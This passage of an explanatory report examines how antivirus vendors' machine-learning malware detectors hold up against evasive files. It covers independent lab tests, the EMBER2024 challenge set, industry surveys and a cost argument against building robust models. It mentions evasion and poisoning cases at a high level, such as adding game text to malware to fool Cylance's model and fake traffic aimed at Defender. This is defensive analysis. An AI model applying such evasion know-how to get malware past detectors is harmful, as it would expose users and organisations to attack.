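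Kaspersky's 2021 result, which was a failure, is the most informative about a model. The table has no figures for Sophos and none for a hardened model from Trend Micro, but that isn't evidence that their products are weak, because vendors can harden their models without disclosing it, and many probably do.

### What independent product tests measure

Buyers more often see results from testing laboratories. These laboratories run finished products against malware or simulated attacks and count the outcomes:

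- AV-Comparatives, in the March 2026 test, gave a product credit whichever layer stopped a file.
- AV-TEST gives points for protection, performance and usability, which includes false alarms.
- SE Labs imitates attacks from the first contact onwards and gives more credit for blocking an attack than for cleaning up after it.
- MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, imitates the known methods of particular attacker groups and records which steps each product detects. It doesn't rank the products.

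All of these tests are useful to someone choosing a product, because customers need protection and don't care which layer provides it. They are much less useful for judging a model, because the product still passes if a reputation lookup or a behavioural rule stops a file that the model scored as harmless.

The choice of malware matters even more. Testers normally collect files that are already circulating or imitate past attacks. Nobody has spent weeks modifying these files to evade the product under test. Some may have been built to evade other products, but the test doesn't separate them from the rest.

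A fragile model can have little effect on a product's test score. Suppose a test uses 10,000 malicious files, including 50 built to evade the product's model, and the model misses 45 of those 50. If later layers stop 96% of the files that the model misses, as they did for Microsoft's product in the AV-Comparatives test, about two of the 45 get through. A perfectly robust model would have raised the product's score by only about 0.02 percentage points.

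The same product could do very badly against an attacker who built every file to evade the model and also knew how to avoid the later layers. To measure this, testers would have to attack the product itself and keep adapting. To check a claim about the model alone, they would also have to record its verdicts separately from those of the other layers, as SE Labs apparently did for BlackBerry Cylance.

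A poor result is equally hard to interpret. If a product misses many files, the model may be weak, or the vendor may have set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

### Files that every engine missed at first

The challenge set in *EMBER2024* comes closer to testing models on evasive malware. To build it, the researchers looked up new files on VirusTotal within 24 hours of their first submission and had them scanned again at least 30 days later. A file entered the set if none of the roughly 70 engines detected it at first and at least five unrelated engines did later. About half of the 6,315 files are 32-bit Windows programs. The rest include 64-bit Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps.

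Most earlier collections are too easy to show whether one model is better than another. According to CrowdStrike's account of *EMBER2024*, the model released with the first EMBER collection had an AUC of 0.99911, which left researchers almost no room to show improvement. CrowdStrike also says that most of the engines used for labelling already include machine learning. The challenge files therefore evaded commercial models as well as signatures, at least in the versions that run on VirusTotal.

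The researchers tested their own decision-tree ensemble on these files. Its ordinary AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.954, but they thought this was misleading because the challenge test had 303,000 harmless files and only 6,315 malicious ones. They preferred the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which summarises the share of a model's alarms that are correct as it detects more of the malware. A perfect model scores 1.

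| Malicious files, each set tested with the same 303,000 harmless files | Number | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| Families that were absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.572 |

Part of this drop is unrelated to evasion. PR AUC falls when malware is rarer, because the same number of false alarms then makes up a larger share of all alarms. Guessing would score 0.5 on the ordinary test set and about 0.02 on the challenge set. The new families are even rarer than the challenge files, yet the model still scored 0.899 on them, so most of the further drop to 0.572 must come from the challenge files themselves.

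The challenge set contains only malware that the industry eventually recognised, so it leaves out the most successful evasions. The researchers' rule would have labelled a malicious file harmless if it still evaded every engine at the second scan, and discarded it if fewer than five unrelated engines detected it.

A buyer could ask a vendor how its model does on the challenge set, but the answer would need to include the date of the version tested, because the files' hashes are public and vendors have had time to add them to their databases. A fair test would use a version of the model from before each file appeared, without cloud lookups, much as SE Labs used a frozen 2015 model in its 2018 test. Even then, the test would only measure how the model handles files that evaded other detectors, and an attacker who adapts to this particular model might evade it more often.

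### How often attackers target models

Vendors would have little reason to build robust models if attackers rarely tried to fool them. Most of the evidence on how often attackers try comes from other industries.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs modified to fool a model.

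One security analyst told interviewers that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Malware and attacks on models are separate problems for most companies, but they overlap for an antivirus vendor because malware is the model's input and its author has an incentive to change it to avoid detection.

The survey by Kumar and colleagues is a poor guide to antivirus vendors. They don't report results separately for the ten cybersecurity organisations, which may not all make detection products. They excluded startups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which was already using monotonic models in Defender, so at least one vendor was well ahead of the typical organisation in the survey.

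In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of attacks in practice. They found no incidents involving adversarial examples in a public database of AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which experts had to review by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. The paper's project page has screenshots of 100 such pages.

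The sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. It would miss a page that an attacker had optimised successfully, because the detector would have confidently labelled it "harmless" and the page would not have gone to the experts. The researchers concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. Their cases also concern phishing and spam, where an attacker can change almost anything on the page, whereas a malware author has to keep a program working.

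In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, and the third-placed team needed 608 but submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of algorithms. A vendor that detects attackers by counting queries might miss someone this skilled, since 320 queries are very few compared with the billions a large cloud service receives in a day.

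A poster by Apruzzese and colleagues describes a spam detector at Facebook with four layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, so few events reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. The poster also reproduces a tweet by Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, as a sign that developers of security products have more urgent priorities than protecting their models. Two of the six researchers behind the poster worked in the research group of Norton, an antivirus vendor, so the view that simple tactics dominate has some support inside the industry.

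*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, cites an earlier set of 15 interviews that found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems in use. An attack can be this simple and still work against a commercial antivirus model. Adding text from a computer game to malware was enough to fool Cylance's model.

More recent surveys add little. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a university's alumni network and at a conference in 2023. Those who had studied security were more likely to worry about attacks on models (p = 0.017), while a degree or course in machine learning made no significant difference (p = 0.101). With only 12 people and several comparisons, either result could be due to chance. The survey also covered professionals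 in general rather than antivirus vendors, so little is known about how vendors set their priorities in 2026.

### The case against robust models

Raff and colleagues turn the rarity of attacks into an argument that most organisations shouldn't build robust models. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z. Let p be the share of all predictions that involve an attack, cₙ the cost of an ordinary mistake and cₐ the cost of a successful attack. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that attacks fool the robust model only as often as ordinary inputs do. The two models then have the same expected cost when

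cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp](1 − A + z).

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = pA. When the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of predictions, a robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, which makes it harder to justify.

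The authors recognise that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If cₐ is ten times cₙ, the same equation gives a break-even loss of about 8.7 points instead of 0.95. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the rate of attacks and their relative cost, and the authors rely on their own judgement for both.

Accuracy is also an awkward measure for antivirus products because it treats missed malware and false alarms as equal. If there are 80 harmless files for every malicious one, and attackers have modified a tenth of the malware to evade the model, attacks make up about 0.12% of all predictions. If every error counts equally, the robust model can therefore lose about 0.12 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. If the lost accuracy is all missed malware, the model can miss roughly another 10% of all malware. If it is all false alarms, the model can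 flag about one more harmless file in every 800. That is over 100 times the rate of 1 in 100,000 that vendors may aim for, and no vendor could accept it.

Several other premises also fit antivirus products poorly:

- Raff and colleagues rate white-box evasion as impractical in general, because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. But anyone who buys a product with a model on the device can get such access, which is why they make an exception for Cylance.
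- They cite work in which gray-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time. In Kaspersky's experiment, an attack through a surrogate worked about as well as one on the model itself, although the attacker there had unusually good data.
- They rate poisoning as unrealistic. Microsoft had already reported fake traffic intended to make Defender trust a certificate.
- They assume that robustness lowers accuracy. Monotonic constraints clearly do, but the commercial behavioural model that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened lost no accuracy in their test.

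The formula also covers only the case where a robust model replaces the ordinary one, but a vendor can run both, as Microsoft did. Running both still takes more computation and adds some false alarms, but the vendor keeps the ordinary model's detections.

Their strongest premise is that attackers have easier methods than attacking the model, such as packing. Raff and colleagues expect that as organisations block these methods, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest ones left, so they want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. AI agents like those Sophos found may make this happen sooner by making such attacks easier.

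They suggest several measures that don't require a robust model. A service can require a credit card or other registration before it makes predictions, replace its model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have experts label a random sample of predictions to estimate how common attacks are. The whole argument depends on how common attacks are, but random sampling is an inefficient way to find out when only one file in 81 is malicious, because 1,000 sampled files would include only about 12 malicious ones. An antivirus vendor would learn more by sampling files that its models passed and a later layer blocked.

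### What vendors leave out

Vendors choose which of their results to publish, and they are less likely to publish one that makes a product look weak. They also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. CrowdStrike cites the need to protect customers' privacy and to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers as barriers to releasing data. Microsoft and Sophos have also withheld technical details. An outsider can't tell whether a vendor is withholding information for legitimate reasons or to hide a poor result.

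Commercial interest also affects vendors' general advice. Microsoft, Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and Sophos all sell layered products, and all say no single model is enough. Cylance, which sold a product built around one model, criticised layered products. The advice to use layers has better support from outside research, such as Song and colleagues' tests.

Some vendors publish unflattering results. Kaspersky published an attack on its own neural network, and Microsoft's slides show that the ensemble detected later malware poorly. Such admissions are more credible than success stories, though Kaspersky's also supports its argument for layered defenses.

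Academic research has a different bias. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these 88, 78 considered only deep learning, although vendors also depend on decision trees, signatures and rules. Only three papers gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time, so it is hard to tell which attacks a criminal would find worthwhile. Papers also cite high success rates more often than low ones. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that Song and colleagues' software evaded commercial products at a rate of 48.3%, but that was the highest of three rates, and the lowest was 32%.

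A vendor could let outsiders check its claims without publishing anything that helps attackers. Kaspersky already runs "transparency centres", secure sites where visitors can inspect its products' source code. Kumar and colleagues propose extending such centres to machine learning, including models that run on customers' devices. Under a confidentiality agreement, a large customer could ask for the model's verdicts separated from those of the other layers, the number of files in each test, the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, and the results of an attack by someone who had the model.
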